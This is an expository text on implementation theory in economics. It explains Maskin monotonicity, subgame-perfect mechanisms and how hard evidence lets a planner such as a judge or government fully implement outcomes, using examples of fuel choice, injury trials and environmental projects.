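# Implementation with Hard Evidence and Verifiable Claims

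## Why one good equilibrium is not enough and why unverifiable claims fall short

Implementation theory is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know something the rule-writer does not. The rule-writer wants an outcome that depends on facts these people know, but they have their own interests in what happens. Leonid Hurwicz formalized the subject in papers of 1960 and 1972, and Eric Maskin found its central theorem in the mid-1970s. For most of its history, theorists assumed that people can freely make any claim, true or false. Since about 2012, economists have studied, in a smaller literature, how much more a rule-writer can achieve when some of these people can also produce evidence.

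A *state*, written s, is a complete description of everything relevant to the right outcome, including what each agent wants and what each can prove. The *planner* is whoever writes and enforces the rules, such as a court, a regulator, a platform or a contract. The *social choice function* f gives the outcome f(s) that the planner wants in each state. The planner doesn't know the state, so cannot just order f(s), and uses a *mechanism* instead. A mechanism specifies the messages that agents may send, and the outcome and payments that follow from each combination of messages.

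Under *complete information*, every agent knows the state, knows that the others know it, and so on, but the planner does not. This strong assumption fits best when there are few agents and all of them saw what happened, as with a homeowner and a contractor in a dispute over a renovation, an example from Serrano's (2003) *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*.

### Partial and full implementation

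In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Maskin (2007) gives an example in which an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. They care mostly about the present in state 1 and mostly about the future in state 2, so they rank the four fuels differently in each state.

| Rank | Alice, state 1 | Bob, state 1 | Alice, state 2 | Bob, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | gas | nuclear | nuclear | oil |
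| Second | oil | oil | gas | gas |
| Third | coal | coal | coal | coal |
| Last | nuclear | gas | oil | nuclear |

The authority wants a fuel that both consumers rank first or second, so f prescribes oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not.

Under the obvious mechanism, the authority asks each of them to name the state, follows the answer if they agree, and tosses a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she always says "state 2", and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so he always says "state 1". The authority therefore tosses the coin every time and gets the right fuel half the time.

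Now suppose the authority fines both consumers whenever their reports differ, and the fine is larger than any change of fuel is worth to either of them. The standard prediction in such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a strategy for each agent such that no agent gains by changing strategy alone. With this fine, truth-telling is a Nash equilibrium in both states, because a consumer who lies alone is fined. But lying together is also an equilibrium. If the state is 1 and both consumers report state 2, the outcome is gas. Bob likes gas least, but he still reports state 2 because he would be fined if he alone told the truth.

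This mechanism achieves *partial implementation*, meaning that in every state at least one equilibrium gives the outcome that f prescribes. *Full implementation* requires every equilibrium in every state to give that outcome. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2024), in *Direct implementation with evidence*, call partial implementation trivial when all agents know the state, because a heavy penalty for disagreement is enough to achieve it. With three or more agents, the planner does not need the penalty. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe a planner who asks everyone for the state and ignores a single dissenter. No single agent can then change the outcome of a unanimous report, so unanimous reports of the true state and of many false states are all equilibria.

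Serrano notes that telling the truth is a natural focal point, meaning an equilibrium that stands out, and cites experimental evidence that people can learn to play it. This makes the bad equilibria less worrying when nobody gains from an agreed lie, but in the fuel game somebody always does. Alice would like both reports to be "state 2" in state 1, and Bob would like both to be "state 1" in state 2.

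Talking beforehand may not help either. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, borrows a game from Robert Aumann in which two players each earn 9 if both take a risky action and 7 if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player earns 0 and the other earns 8. It is an equilibrium for both to take the risk, and also for both to play safe. Each player wants the other to take the risk, whatever he plans to do himself, so the other player learns very little from his promise to take it.

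Unlike an ordinary observer of games, a planner can choose the game. In the fuel example, Maskin replaces the reports with two choices. Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and neither says anything about the state.

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Top** | oil | coal |
| **Alice: Bottom** | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear power to gas. Alice's best response to Left is Top, because she prefers oil to nuclear power. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best response is Right, because he prefers gas to nuclear power. Each state has exactly one equilibrium, and it gives the right fuel, so the game achieves full implementation without fines or evidence.

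### Maskin monotonicity and preference reversals

The second mechanism works because it offers choices that the agents make differently in different states. Alice always chooses gas over oil, and Bob always chooses oil over gas, so the planner learns nothing about the state by offering only those two fuels. But Alice chooses oil over nuclear power in state 1 and nuclear power over oil in state 2. Economists call this a *preference reversal*, meaning that an agent prefers a to b in one state and b to a in another. When an agent has a reversal, the planner can offer the two options and see which one the agent takes, instead of relying on what the agent says about the state.

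Maskin's theorem says which reversals Nash implementation needs. The condition, now known as *Maskin monotonicity*, requires that if f picks outcome a in state s, and a does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking as the state changes to s′, then f must also pick a in s′. Write u_i(a, s) for the value of outcome a to agent i in state s. In symbols, f is Maskin-monotonic if, for all states s and s′:

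> If, for every agent i and every outcome b, u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(b, s) implies u_i(f(s), s′) ≥ u_i(b, s′), then f(s′) = f(s).

Read the other way round, a change in the prescribed outcome requires a witness. If f(s′) differs from f(s), there must be some agent i and some outcome b with

> u_i(f(s), s) ≥ u_i(b, s) and u_i(b, s′) > u_i(f(s), s′).

To see why full Nash implementation requires this, suppose a mechanism implements f, and take an equilibrium that gives f(s) in state s. No agent can reach an outcome he prefers to f(s) by changing his message alone. Now suppose the state is s′ and f(s) has not fallen in anyone's ranking. The outcomes each agent can reach are still no better for him than f(s), so the same messages form an equilibrium in s′ and still give f(s). Since every equilibrium in s′ must give f(s′), f(s) = f(s′).

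A slight change to the fuel example shows how the condition can fail. Bob now has his state 1 ranking in both states. Alice ranks gas first and oil second in both, but she ranks coal above nuclear power in state 1 and below it in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Alice's ranking of coal and nuclear power reverses between the states, but oil does not fall relative to any other fuel in either person's ranking. Any equilibrium that gives oil in state 1 is therefore also an equilibrium in state 2, so no mechanism can fully implement this f in Nash equilibrium.

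Monotonicity is also nearly sufficient. With at least three agents, it is enough if f also satisfies no veto power, which means that f allows any outcome that all agents but one rank top. Maskin and Sjostrom give the standard construction. Every agent names a state and an outcome, and the planner follows a unanimous answer. A lone dissenter gets the outcome he asks for only if he would like it no better than theirs in the state the others have named, so he cannot gain by dissenting when that state is the true one. If the others have named a false state, monotonicity guarantees that some agent's ranking has reversed. That agent gains by dissenting, so the agreed lie that survived the fine fails here. A separate contest in numbers settles wider disagreements.

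Planners can also use reversals that do not involve f(s), if agents move in sequence. John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed this in 1988, and Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, set out a simple version of their mechanism. Applied to the altered fuel example, with a fine F larger than any change of fuel is worth to either consumer, it runs as follows:

1. Alice claims a state.
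2. Bob accepts the claim, and the authority supplies the fuel that f prescribes for it, or he challenges.
3. After a challenge, Alice pays F and chooses between coal and nuclear power, and the authority supplies what she chooses. Bob receives F if her choice contradicts her claim and pays F if it fits.

We can solve this game by working backwards. At the last step, Alice owes F whatever she does, so she takes the fuel she prefers, which is coal in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2. Bob can foresee this, so he challenges exactly the false claims. Alice can foresee his challenges, and a false claim would cost her more than any fuel is worth, so she tells the truth and no one pays anything.

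This reasoning uses *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium because the strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. Suppose the state is 2, and Alice claims state 1 and plans to choose coal if challenged. Bob would lose F by challenging, so he accepts, and Alice gets oil, which she prefers to nuclear power. This is a Nash equilibrium with the wrong outcome. Subgame perfection excludes it because, once Bob had challenged, Alice would do better to choose nuclear power than to carry out her threat to choose coal.

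Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Implementation with Evidence*, cite work after Moore and Repullo's showing that Maskin monotonicity becomes necessary again if such a mechanism must also work when information is only almost complete. Maskin and Sjostrom also observe that some of the most permissive mechanisms punish deviations with outcomes so wasteful that the agents would want to renegotiate them. If everyone expects this renegotiation, the threat no longer deters anyone.

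### When preferences do not depend on the state

All of these mechanisms require someone's preferences to change with the state, which doesn't happen in many disputes. The standard example, from Ben-Porath and Lipman, is a personal injury trial. The judge wants the defendant to pay compensation equal to the damage, but only the plaintiff and defendant know what the damage was. Whether the injury was a bruise or a broken spine, the plaintiff wants to receive more money and the defendant wants to pay less.

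Suppose the damage is either 10,000 or 100,000 dollars. The plaintiff prefers the larger award in both states and the defendant prefers the smaller, so there is no preference reversal to exploit. Monotonicity also fails because an award of 10,000 does not fall in anyone's ranking when the damage is 100,000, so a monotonic f would have to award 10,000 in that case as well.

No mechanism can avoid this problem if all its messages are *cheap talk*, meaning messages that agents can send at no cost in every state. In any two states s and s′, the agents have the same messages, the same combinations of messages lead to the same awards and fines, and the agents rank those results in the same way. The two states therefore produce the same game, with the same equilibria. Full implementation requires every equilibrium to give f(s) in state s and f(s′) in state s′, so f(s) = f(s′). Since this holds for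 every pair of states, a planner can fully implement only constant social choice functions. A judge who relies on cheap talk can therefore achieve full implementation only by awarding the same sum in every case.

Ben-Porath and Lipman stress that this argument holds for any class of mechanisms and any equilibrium concept, not just Nash, so having agents move in sequence does not help. Neither does *virtual implementation*, which requires only that the right outcome occur with probability close to one. Kartik and Tercieux note that neither approach helps when preferences over outcomes stay fixed.

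Partial implementation is still easy. The judge can ask both parties for the damage, award the sum they agree on, and fine both heavily if they disagree. Telling the truth is then an equilibrium, but so is agreeing on 10,000 in both states, or on 100,000 in both states. Nothing in the rules connects the equilibrium the parties play to the injury the plaintiff suffered. If the defendant expects the plaintiff to say 100,000 whatever the actual damage, the defendant's best reply is to say 100,000 too. Likewise, a defendant who is expected to insist on 10,000 can make the plaintiff agree to that. The award then depends on who can hold out, and the judge cannot tell it from an honest one.

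Fixed preferences of this kind are common. Ben-Porath and Lipman mention departments that compete for a budget, where each wants as much as it can get and the organisation wants the money to go where it will do the most good. Banerjee and colleagues add a buyer who sues a supplier over defective parts, and a government that consults builders who always want to build and environmental groups that always urge caution. In each case, the planner cares about a fact that does not affect the agents' preferences. Classical theory mostly excluded such cases by letting f depend only on those preferences. Ben-Porath and Lipman describe this restriction as in a sense a result, since without evidence no f that depends on anything else can be implemented.

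The proof assumes that agents have the same messages available in every state, but this premise can be changed. A plaintiff with a broken spine can show the judge an X-ray of it, while a plaintiff with a bruise has no such X-ray. Although both want as much money as they can get, they no longer face the same game. What can a planner implement if agents can send some messages only when those messages are true?

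## What hard evidence is and which outcomes it can separate

*Hard evidence* is a message that an agent can send only in some states, such as an X-ray of a broken spine. A judge who sees the X-ray can rule out every state in which it would not exist, whereas cheap talk rules out no states because an agent can send it in any of them.

### Naming evidence by what it proves

S denotes the set of all states, and an *event* is any set of states. For example, the event "the damage is at least 50,000 dollars" is the set of states in which that is true. Ben-Porath and Lipman describe the evidence of agent i in state s by M_i(s), the set of events that the agent can prove in that state. Proving an event E means presenting something that shows the true state is in E. Proving a smaller event is stronger evidence because it leaves fewer states possible. Proving S rules out no states, since S contains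 all of them.

Bull and Watson (2004), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, give the example of a debtor and a creditor who disagree about whether the debtor has paid. The example has two states, "paid" and "unpaid", and five documents, a term that here includes testimony.

| Document | Who has it | Exists if paid | Exists if unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | debtor | yes | no |
| Cancelled cheque | debtor | yes | no |
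| Testimony of the debtor's friend | debtor | yes | yes |
| Bank notice of a bounced cheque | creditor | no | yes |
| Testimony of the creditor's colleague | creditor | yes | yes |

The receipt and the cancelled cheque exist in exactly the same states, so they prove the same event, {paid}, and the debtor needs only one of them. The friend would testify to the payment whether or not it took place. A court may call this testimony evidence, but it proves only S, so in the theory it is cheap talk. The five documents therefore reduce to

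> M_debtor(paid) = {S, {paid}} and M_debtor(unpaid) = {S},
>
> M_creditor(paid) = {S} and M_creditor(unpaid) = {S, {unpaid}}.

Evidence sets always have two properties:

1. If E is in M_i(s), then s is in E.
2. If E is in M_i(s), then E is in M_i(s′) for every state s′ in E.

The first property means that an agent cannot prove anything false. The second means that if an agent can prove an event in one of its states, he can prove it in all of them. Both properties follow from how we name the evidence, and Banerjee and colleagues stress that they are not assumptions. We name each document by the list of states in which the agent would have it. If the agent has the document in state s, then s is on the list, which is the first property. If s′ is also on the list, then the agent has the document in s′ too, which is the second.

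The important assumption is that the planner's list is correct. A planner may wrongly believe that receipts exist only after payment, when any debtor can forge one at no cost. A receipt is then correctly named S and proves no more than the friend's testimony.

### Why it is hard to prove a negative

Ben-Porath and Lipman illustrate their definition with a piano. In state p, agent 1 can play it, and in state np he cannot. If he can play, he can prove it by performing a piece. If he cannot, all he can do is make random noises, and a pianist could make the same noises. His evidence is therefore

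> M_1(p) = {S, {p}} and M_1(np) = {S}.

The example goes back to *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995), which credits it to Mike Peters. To prove np, the agent would need to do something he could do only if he were unable to play, but people who have an ability can usually pretend they lack it.

Possessions work the same way. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, imagine someone who may have found a rare coin on an archaeological expedition. If he found one, he can show it to the court, but if he shows nothing, the court cannot tell whether he found no coin or hid it. Quantities give an intermediate case, which Kartik and Tercieux use in an example about paying workers for their output. A worker who has made ten units can show all ten or any smaller number, so he can prove that he made at least ten but not that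 he made no more than ten.

Some negative claims can be proved. A creditor can prove that a debtor did not pay if the debtor's cheque bounced, because the bank then issues a notice that would not otherwise exist. An agent who cannot play the piano has no comparable evidence to prove it.

Bull and Watson (2004) say that an agent gives *positive evidence* of state a by showing a document that exists only in a. If a document would exist in state a but not in state b, failing to show it is *negative evidence* of b. Negative evidence is much weaker because the agent can choose not to show the document in a and cannot show it in b, so it can arise in both states.

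### Refuting a claim

Agents often use evidence to show that someone else's claim is false. A piece of evidence *refutes* a state if it could not exist in that state, or in other words if it proves an event that does not contain the state. An agent can refute s′ when the true state is s if he has some evidence in s that he would lack in s′. In symbols,

> agent i can refute s′ in state s if and only if M_i(s) ⊈ M_i(s′).

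The first property implies that no one can refute the true state. Refutation often works in only one direction. For example, the pianist can refute np, but someone who cannot play has no way to refute p.

Banerjee and colleagues give a larger example, based on the government that consults builders and environmental groups. The government wants to allow a project if the threat to the environment is low, shrink it if the threat is medium, and scrap it if the threat is high. It consults one construction firm and one environmental group, which both know the threat level. The firm always wants the largest project, and the group always wants the smallest. Discoveries of environmental damage serve as evidence. They can show that the threat is worse than someone says, but never that it is milder. A high threat is so obvious that both agents can prove it.

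| Events each agent can prove | Low threat | Medium threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | S | S, {medium, high} | S, {medium, high}, {high} |
| Environmental group | S | S | S, {high} |

Suppose the threat is medium. The firm wants the government to believe that it is low, and only the firm can refute this. The group wants the government to believe that the threat is high, and nobody can refute that because neither agent can prove that worse damage does not exist.

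### Presenting everything at once

An agent who presents all his evidence together proves that the true state is in every one of the events he can prove. He therefore proves their intersection, which is the set of states that they all have in common. An evidence structure satisfies *normality* if every agent can do this in every state:

> E_i*(s) = ⋂ {E : E is in M_i(s)}, and E_i*(s) is itself in M_i(s).

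Banerjee and colleagues call E_i*(s) the agent's *tightest* evidence. For the firm, this evidence is S when the threat is low, {medium, high} when the threat is medium, and {high} when the threat is high. For the worker who made ten units, it is the event "at least ten units".

Suppose an agent can present E_i*(s), its tightest evidence in state s, in some other state s′. By the first property, s′ is in E_i*(s), and so it is in every event in M_i(s). By the second property, the agent can then prove all those events in s′ as well. In any state where the agent can present E_i*(s), it therefore has all the evidence it has in s. Bull and Watson define normality this way in their 2002 paper and speak of "maximal" evidence.

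Normality fails if a limit on time or effort stops agents from presenting all their evidence. Suppose that in state 1 an agent has two documents, one that exists in states 1 and 2 and one that exists in states 1 and 3. Together they prove that the state is 1. If a hearing leaves time for only one document, the agent can prove {1, 2} or {1, 3} but not {1}. Only some mechanisms need normality, and a planner can sometimes get around the problem by giving the agent several opportunities to present evidence.

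Normality can hold even when an agent cannot present every combination of documents. The debtor's receipt proves as much as the receipt and the cancelled cheque together, so the debtor can prove just as much in a court that accepts only one document.

### Why the planner cannot force anyone to present evidence

A judge who knows that the relevant documents are in a particular bank safe, and has the legal authority to open it, can read them whatever the parties want. Ben-Porath and Lipman set such cases aside because they raise no question of incentives. Usually the planner does not know whether the evidence exists or where to look for it, as with the rare coin. Bull and Watson call the choice to present evidence *inalienable*. The planner can attach any consequence to presenting or withholding evidence, but the agent makes the choice. In state s, a mechanism must therefore let agent i present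 whatever he likes from M_i(s), along with any cheap talk the planner asks for.

A severe enough penalty can make people present the evidence they have, but it also punishes people who have none. Suppose a school wants to know which applicants can play the piano, so it fines everyone who does not perform a piece. If the fine is large enough, the applicants who can play will perform, and only those who cannot play will pay it. The school would rather fine only those who can play but choose not to, but it cannot enforce that rule without already knowing who can play.

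The school could instead fine only applicants who say they can play and then do not. An applicant who cannot play avoids this fine by telling the truth, but a pianist who wants to hide his skill can also avoid it by saying he cannot play. The fine deters people from overstating what they can prove, but not from understating it.

Legal systems do order parties to hand over documents. Bull and Watson (2004) conclude that a strong system of enforced discovery would reduce the problem of negative evidence but is typically infeasible.

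In some settings the planner has more control over evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, study contracts that can bind a single agent to present a particular piece of evidence. The planner offers a menu of contracts, each specifying an outcome and the evidence that goes with it. The agent can still hide a document by choosing a contract that does not require it, but the planner can exclude evidence it does not want the agent to use. They find that this ability is valuable in general, but has no value if some outcome is the worst one for the agent in every state, because the planner can then attach that outcome to any evidence it wants to exclude. A large fine can serve as that outcome, so control over evidence matters less to planners who can impose one.

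### Earlier work and the revelation principle

Of the main studies of implementation with evidence listed in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities* (2026), the earliest is Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). They consider a single agent whose possible reports depend on the true state, and ask when the *revelation principle* holds. This principle says that if any mechanism gives the right outcomes in equilibrium, so does one in which agents report what they know and have no reason to lie. With cheap talk, it holds because the planner can use the agents' truthful reports to work out what they would have said in the original mechanism, then act as if they had said it. With evidence this may not work, because the planner cannot present a document on behalf of an agent.

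Green and Laffont give an example with three states and two outcomes, x and y, in which the agent prefers y in every state. *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) sets out the example in full.

| True state | Reports the agent can make | Outcome the planner wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" or "2" | x |
| 2 | "2" or "3" | y |
| 3 | "3" | y |

The planner can get the right outcomes by choosing y if the agent reports "3" and x otherwise. In state 1 the agent cannot report "3", so he gets x. In states 2 and 3 he reports "3" and gets y. But this mechanism depends on the agent giving a false report in state 2. If the planner wants truthful reports, it must choose y when the agent reports "2". The agent will then report "2" in state 1 as well, and get y when the planner wants x.

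In this example, the agent can report "1" only in state 1, "2" only in states 1 and 2, and "3" only in states 2 and 3, so the reports prove {1}, {1, 2} and {2, 3} respectively. The planner wants to know whether the state is 1, and only "3" rules that out. In state 2, reports "2" and "3" would together prove {2}, but the agent can present only one of them, so normality fails. If he could present both, the planner could ask him to tell the truth and present all his evidence, and choose y whenever the evidence rules out state 1.

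Green and Laffont show that the revelation principle holds under a *nested range condition*, which requires that if the agent can report s′ in state s and s″ in state s′, he can also report s″ in state s. The example violates this condition because the agent can report "2" in state 1 and "3" in state 2, but not "3" in state 1. Bull and Watson find that normality plays the same role when agents present evidence together with cheap talk, and argue that real evidence commonly satisfies it.

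Strausz recovers the principle without either condition by treating the evidence as part of the outcome. The agent first claims a state, and the rules then determine the outcome and the proof he must present to get it. In the example, an agent who claims state 2 gets y only if he backs the claim with the report "3", which he cannot make in state 1.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) notes that the revelation principle can fail when the true state limits what an agent can do, as it does in the debates the paper studies.

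Even where the revelation principle holds, it guarantees only that telling the truth is one equilibrium, so it is a result about partial implementation. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that the principle holds in every environment if and only if the planner judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. A planner who worries about bad equilibria therefore cannot assume that asking for honest reports is as good as any other mechanism.

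Kartik and Tercieux point out that most of the early work on evidence in mechanisms concerned partial implementation. Bull and Watson chose it in their 2002 paper because they wanted to study the revelation principle. In their 2004 paper, they get full implementation with almost no extra work. The court in that paper can only move money from one party to the other, so whatever one gains the other loses. All equilibria of such a *zero-sum* game give the same payoffs, so there is no separate bad equilibrium to rule out.

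Lipman and Seppi came closer to the problem of full implementation. They asked when a decision-maker can reliably work out the truth from what interested parties say, while knowing very little about their preferences or strategies. They found that surprisingly little evidence is enough if the decision-maker knows that the parties have conflicting preferences. But they assumed that all parties have the same evidence and, in most of their analysis, that the parties take turns speaking, once each.

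### Which outcomes evidence can separate

Ben-Porath and Lipman allow each agent to have different evidence and require every equilibrium to give the right outcome. Their central condition is *measurability*, which says that f can differ between two states only if some agent's evidence differs between them. In symbols, for all states s and s′:

> If M_i(s) = M_i(s′) for every agent i, then f(s) = f(s′).

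When the agents' preferences do not depend on the state, full implementation requires measurability. The proof extends the earlier argument about cheap talk. If every agent has the same evidence in s and s′, they can use the same cheap talk and present the same evidence at every point in both states. Any mechanism therefore produces the same game in both states, with the same equilibria, so it can fully implement f only if f(s) = f(s′).

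As before, the proof holds for any mechanism and any equilibrium concept. The cheap-talk result is the special case in which M_i(s) = {S} for every agent in every state. If preferences vary with the state, measurability is no longer necessary, because the planner can sometimes use preference reversals instead.

Measurability requires much less than proof of the true state. The worker who made ten units cannot prove that he made exactly ten, but his evidence at ten units differs from his evidence at nine or eleven, so measurability allows a different payment for every level of output. In general, if f(s) and f(s′) differ, it is enough that some agent could refute s′ if the state were s, or refute s if the state were s′. Nobody can refute a claim of high threat when the threat is medium, but both agents can refute a claim of medium threat when the threat is high, so measurability allows f to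 assign the two states different outcomes.

Banerjee and colleagues vary their example to show what the condition excludes. If the firm has no evidence when the threat is medium, both agents have the same evidence under a low threat as under a medium one, so the government must make the same decision in both cases. In a second variation, the only evidence left is one document, which proves a high threat and which only one agent has. The government must still treat low and medium threats alike, but measurability allows it to treat a high threat differently.

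In the injury trial, the plaintiff has an X-ray if the damage is 100,000 dollars and no evidence if it is 10,000 dollars. The defendant never has evidence. The judge awards 100,000 dollars if the plaintiff shows the X-ray and 10,000 dollars otherwise. A plaintiff who has the X-ray will show it to get the larger award, and a plaintiff without it has nothing to show. The right award is therefore the only equilibrium outcome in each state, and the judge does not need to ask the defendant anything.

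### When the only witness prefers to stay silent

The judge's rule works because the plaintiff has the evidence and gains by showing it. Ben-Porath and Lipman show that a single agent who gains by hiding evidence can prevent a measurable f from being implemented. Suppose the government consults only the firm, and the threat is either low or medium. The firm has a damaging study if the threat is medium and no evidence if it is low. The government wants to allow the full project under a low threat and a smaller one under a medium threat. This f is measurable because the firm's evidence differs between the two states.

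No mechanism can implement f. If one did, then when the threat is low, the firm could get the full project by answering the government's questions without the study, which does not exist in that case. When the threat is medium, the firm could hide the study and give the same answers. It would again get the full project, which it prefers to the smaller one, so no equilibrium would give it the smaller project, as f requires.

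The argument depends on two facts about the firm:

> M_firm(low) ⊂ M_firm(medium) and u_firm(f(low)) > u_firm(f(medium)).

The first means that the firm can imitate the state in which it has less to show, and the second means that it wants to. In the injury trial, a plaintiff with a broken spine could also hide the X-ray and imitate a plaintiff with a bruise, but would lose 90,000 dollars.

Larger fines do not help the government. If the firm has to pay a fine whenever it fails to produce a study, it also has to pay when the threat is low and there is no study to produce. A large enough payment would get the firm to hand over the study, but f prescribes a smaller project and no payment.

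Adding a second agent is not always enough either. In Bull and Watson's 2004 model, two parties know the state, but the court can only transfer money between them. Bull and Watson justify this restriction on the grounds that the parties would renegotiate any rule that wasted money. Suppose the only document is one that party 1 has in state a. The court can never make party 1 pay more in state a than in state b, because the states differ only in that party 1 has an extra option in state a, and an extra option cannot leave a party worse off in a zero-sum game. In general, a party can receive more in state a than in state b only if he has positive evidence of a or the other party has positive evidence of b. Measurability is therefore not sufficient in this model, because it also matters who has the evidence.

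In Ben-Porath and Lipman's model, the planner can fine either of the two agents without giving the money to the other. Suppose the government also consults the environmental group. When the threat is medium, the group has no evidence of its own but knows that the firm has a study. The government can now reward the group for challenging a false claim by the firm and fine it for challenging a true one.

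## Claim, challenge and proof in sequence

The government has to find out whether the firm's claim was false in order to reward and fine the group correctly, and the only document that could settle this is in the firm's files. The firm will hide the study if showing it means losing the full project. Ben-Porath and Lipman solve this with rules under which showing the study doesn't affect the project. The firm claims a threat level, the group may challenge the claim, and the firm can show the study only after a challenge. By then the claim has already determined the project, so showing the study only saves the firm a small sum.

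This game is their Example 1, the simplest case of their Theorem 1. The theorem covers every measurable f, provided that there are at least two agents, the planner can make transfers, and the stakes are bounded. Agent i's total payoff is u_i(a, s) + t_i, where t_i is the transfer to agent i. Bounded stakes means that, for some number V, no change of outcome is worth more than V to any agent in any state. Under these conditions, the planner can design a game in which agents move one at a time, each seeing all earlier moves, and in which every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives f(s) without any transfers.

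### Solving the game backwards

As before, the threat is either low or medium, and the firm has the study only if it is medium. The firm values the full project at 10 more than the smaller one, and the group values the smaller project at 10 more than the full one. The government chooses a fine F that is larger than these stakes, say 12, and a small reward ε, say 1. The game then runs as follows:

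1. The firm claims that the threat is low or that it is medium.
2. The group accepts the claim, and the government carries out the project that f prescribes for it, or the group challenges.
3. After a challenge, the firm may show the study. The government carries out the project that f prescribes for the firm's claim in any case, and makes the transfers below.

| Transfers to firm and group after a challenge | Firm claimed "medium" | Firm claimed "low" |
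|---|---|---|
| Firm shows the study | −F, −F (−12, −12) | −F, F (−12, 12) |
| Firm shows nothing | −F − ε, F (−13, 12) | −F − ε, −F (−13, −12) |

At the last step, a firm that has the study shows it, because this saves the firm 1 and changes nothing else it cares about. A firm without the study cannot show it. The group can therefore predict the outcome of each challenge. The next table gives the payoffs, counting the less-preferred project as 0 for each agent.

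| Threat | Firm's claim | Group's payoff if it accepts | Group's payoff if it challenges | Firm's payoff, given the group's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | "medium" | 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Medium | "low" | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| Low | "low" | 0 | −12 | 10 |
| Low | "medium" | 10 | 22 | −13 |

The group challenges every false claim and no true ones. When the threat is medium, the firm gets 0 by telling the truth and −2 by lying. When the threat is low, it gets 10 by telling the truth and −13 by lying. So the firm tells the truth in both states, the group accepts the claim, and no one pays anything.

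The result does not depend on which project the firm or the group prefers. A challenge never changes the project, so the group only has to consider whether it will win or lose 12. A false claim costs the firm at least 12, which is more than any project is worth to it.

### Why the study affects only the small payment

The firm pays at least 12 after any challenge, even if its claim was true. If the government fined the firm only when the study showed that it had lied, the firm would hide the study, as it did when the government consulted nobody else. The firm controls the evidence, so the large fine cannot depend on what the evidence shows. An honest firm is protected because the group would lose 12 by challenging it.

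The group's payment depends on the study. This is safe as long as the firm doesn't care what the group wins or loses. At the last step, the firm chooses between paying 12 and paying 13.

These rules can require the government to make odd decisions. If the firm claims a low threat and then shows a study proving a medium one, the government must still allow the full project. This never happens in equilibrium, because the group never challenges the firm's claim and the firm never shows the study. The firm is honest because of what would happen if it lied, and the government gets the right project without seeing any evidence.

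No agent presents evidence more than once, and a single document is enough, so Theorem 1 does not require normality.

### Choosing between options as a form of proof

The game resembles the three-step game between Alice and Bob, which follows a mechanism from Moore and Repullo's *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (1988). In that game, Alice's final choice between two fuels took the place of proof. Here, the firm's preferences do not change with the state, so the government provides the missing incentive by paying 1 for the study.

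Ben-Porath and Lipman make the comparison exact by treating the presentation of evidence as part of the outcome. Imagine that the firm could show a study that does not exist, but only at a cost K greater than ε. It then compares two options:

> show the study and receive ε, or show nothing and receive nothing.

The first option is better by ε when the threat is medium and worse by K − ε when the threat is low. This is a preference reversal, even though the firm's ranking of the projects never changes.

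The planner needs to know different things for the two mechanisms. Moore and Repullo apply theirs to a public good, such as a bridge, where the planner wants to base both the decision and each household's contribution on the households' preferences. For every false claim a household might make about its preferences, the planner needs a pair of options that would expose it. To find these pairs, the planner must know which preferences are possible and how they differ. In the evidence game, the planner only needs to know how large a fine will outweigh the stakes.

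### More states and more agents

With more states and agents, each agent has a round in which he makes a claim and the next agent checks it. Agent 1 checks the last agent. In the round of agent i:

1. Agent i claims a state c.
2. The next agent repeats c, which counts as accepting it, or challenges by naming another state c′.
3. After a challenge, agent i may present evidence. The planner then carries out f(c), makes the transfers, and ends the game.

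The planner does not know the true state, but can compare the evidence that agent i would have in c and in c′:

- If agent i could refute c in state c′, the planner invites him to refute c. The challenge succeeds if he does.
- If he could not, but could refute c′ in state c, the planner invites him to refute c′. The challenge succeeds if he does not.
- If he would have the same evidence in both states, the challenge fails.

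A challenger receives F if the challenge succeeds and pays F if it fails. Agent i pays F either way, plus ε if he does not present the refutation the planner invited.

Suppose the true state is s and agent i claims a state c that misrepresents his own evidence, so that M_i(c) differs from M_i(s). The next agent can win a challenge by naming s. If agent i has some evidence in s that he would lack in c, he refutes his own claim to save ε. Otherwise he has less evidence than he would have in c, so the planner invites him to refute s. He fails, because nobody can refute the true state. If his claim fits his evidence, every challenge to it fails.

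The example with three threat levels shows why the planner sometimes asks for a refutation of the state the challenger names. When the threat is medium, nobody can refute the environmental group's claim that it is high, but the firm can challenge the claim by naming the medium level. If the threat were high, the group would have evidence ruling out a medium one, so the government asks for that evidence. The group has none, and the firm collects F.

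These rounds do not force every agent to name the true state. The group has no evidence under a low or medium threat, so it can safely claim "low" when the threat is medium. The firm's evidence differs at all three levels, so it has to say "medium". The planner looks for the states in which every agent would have the evidence that his claim implies. The true state is always one of them, and by measurability f prescribes the same outcome in all of them.

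### Who receives the fines

When the group challenges a true claim, both agents pay and the government collects 24 or 25. It cannot return the money to either of them without changing their incentives, but it could give the money to a third agent. Ben-Porath and Lipman therefore balance the budget when there are at least three agents, so that all transfers add up to zero even after a mistaken challenge. Moore and Repullo make the same observation about their own mechanism.

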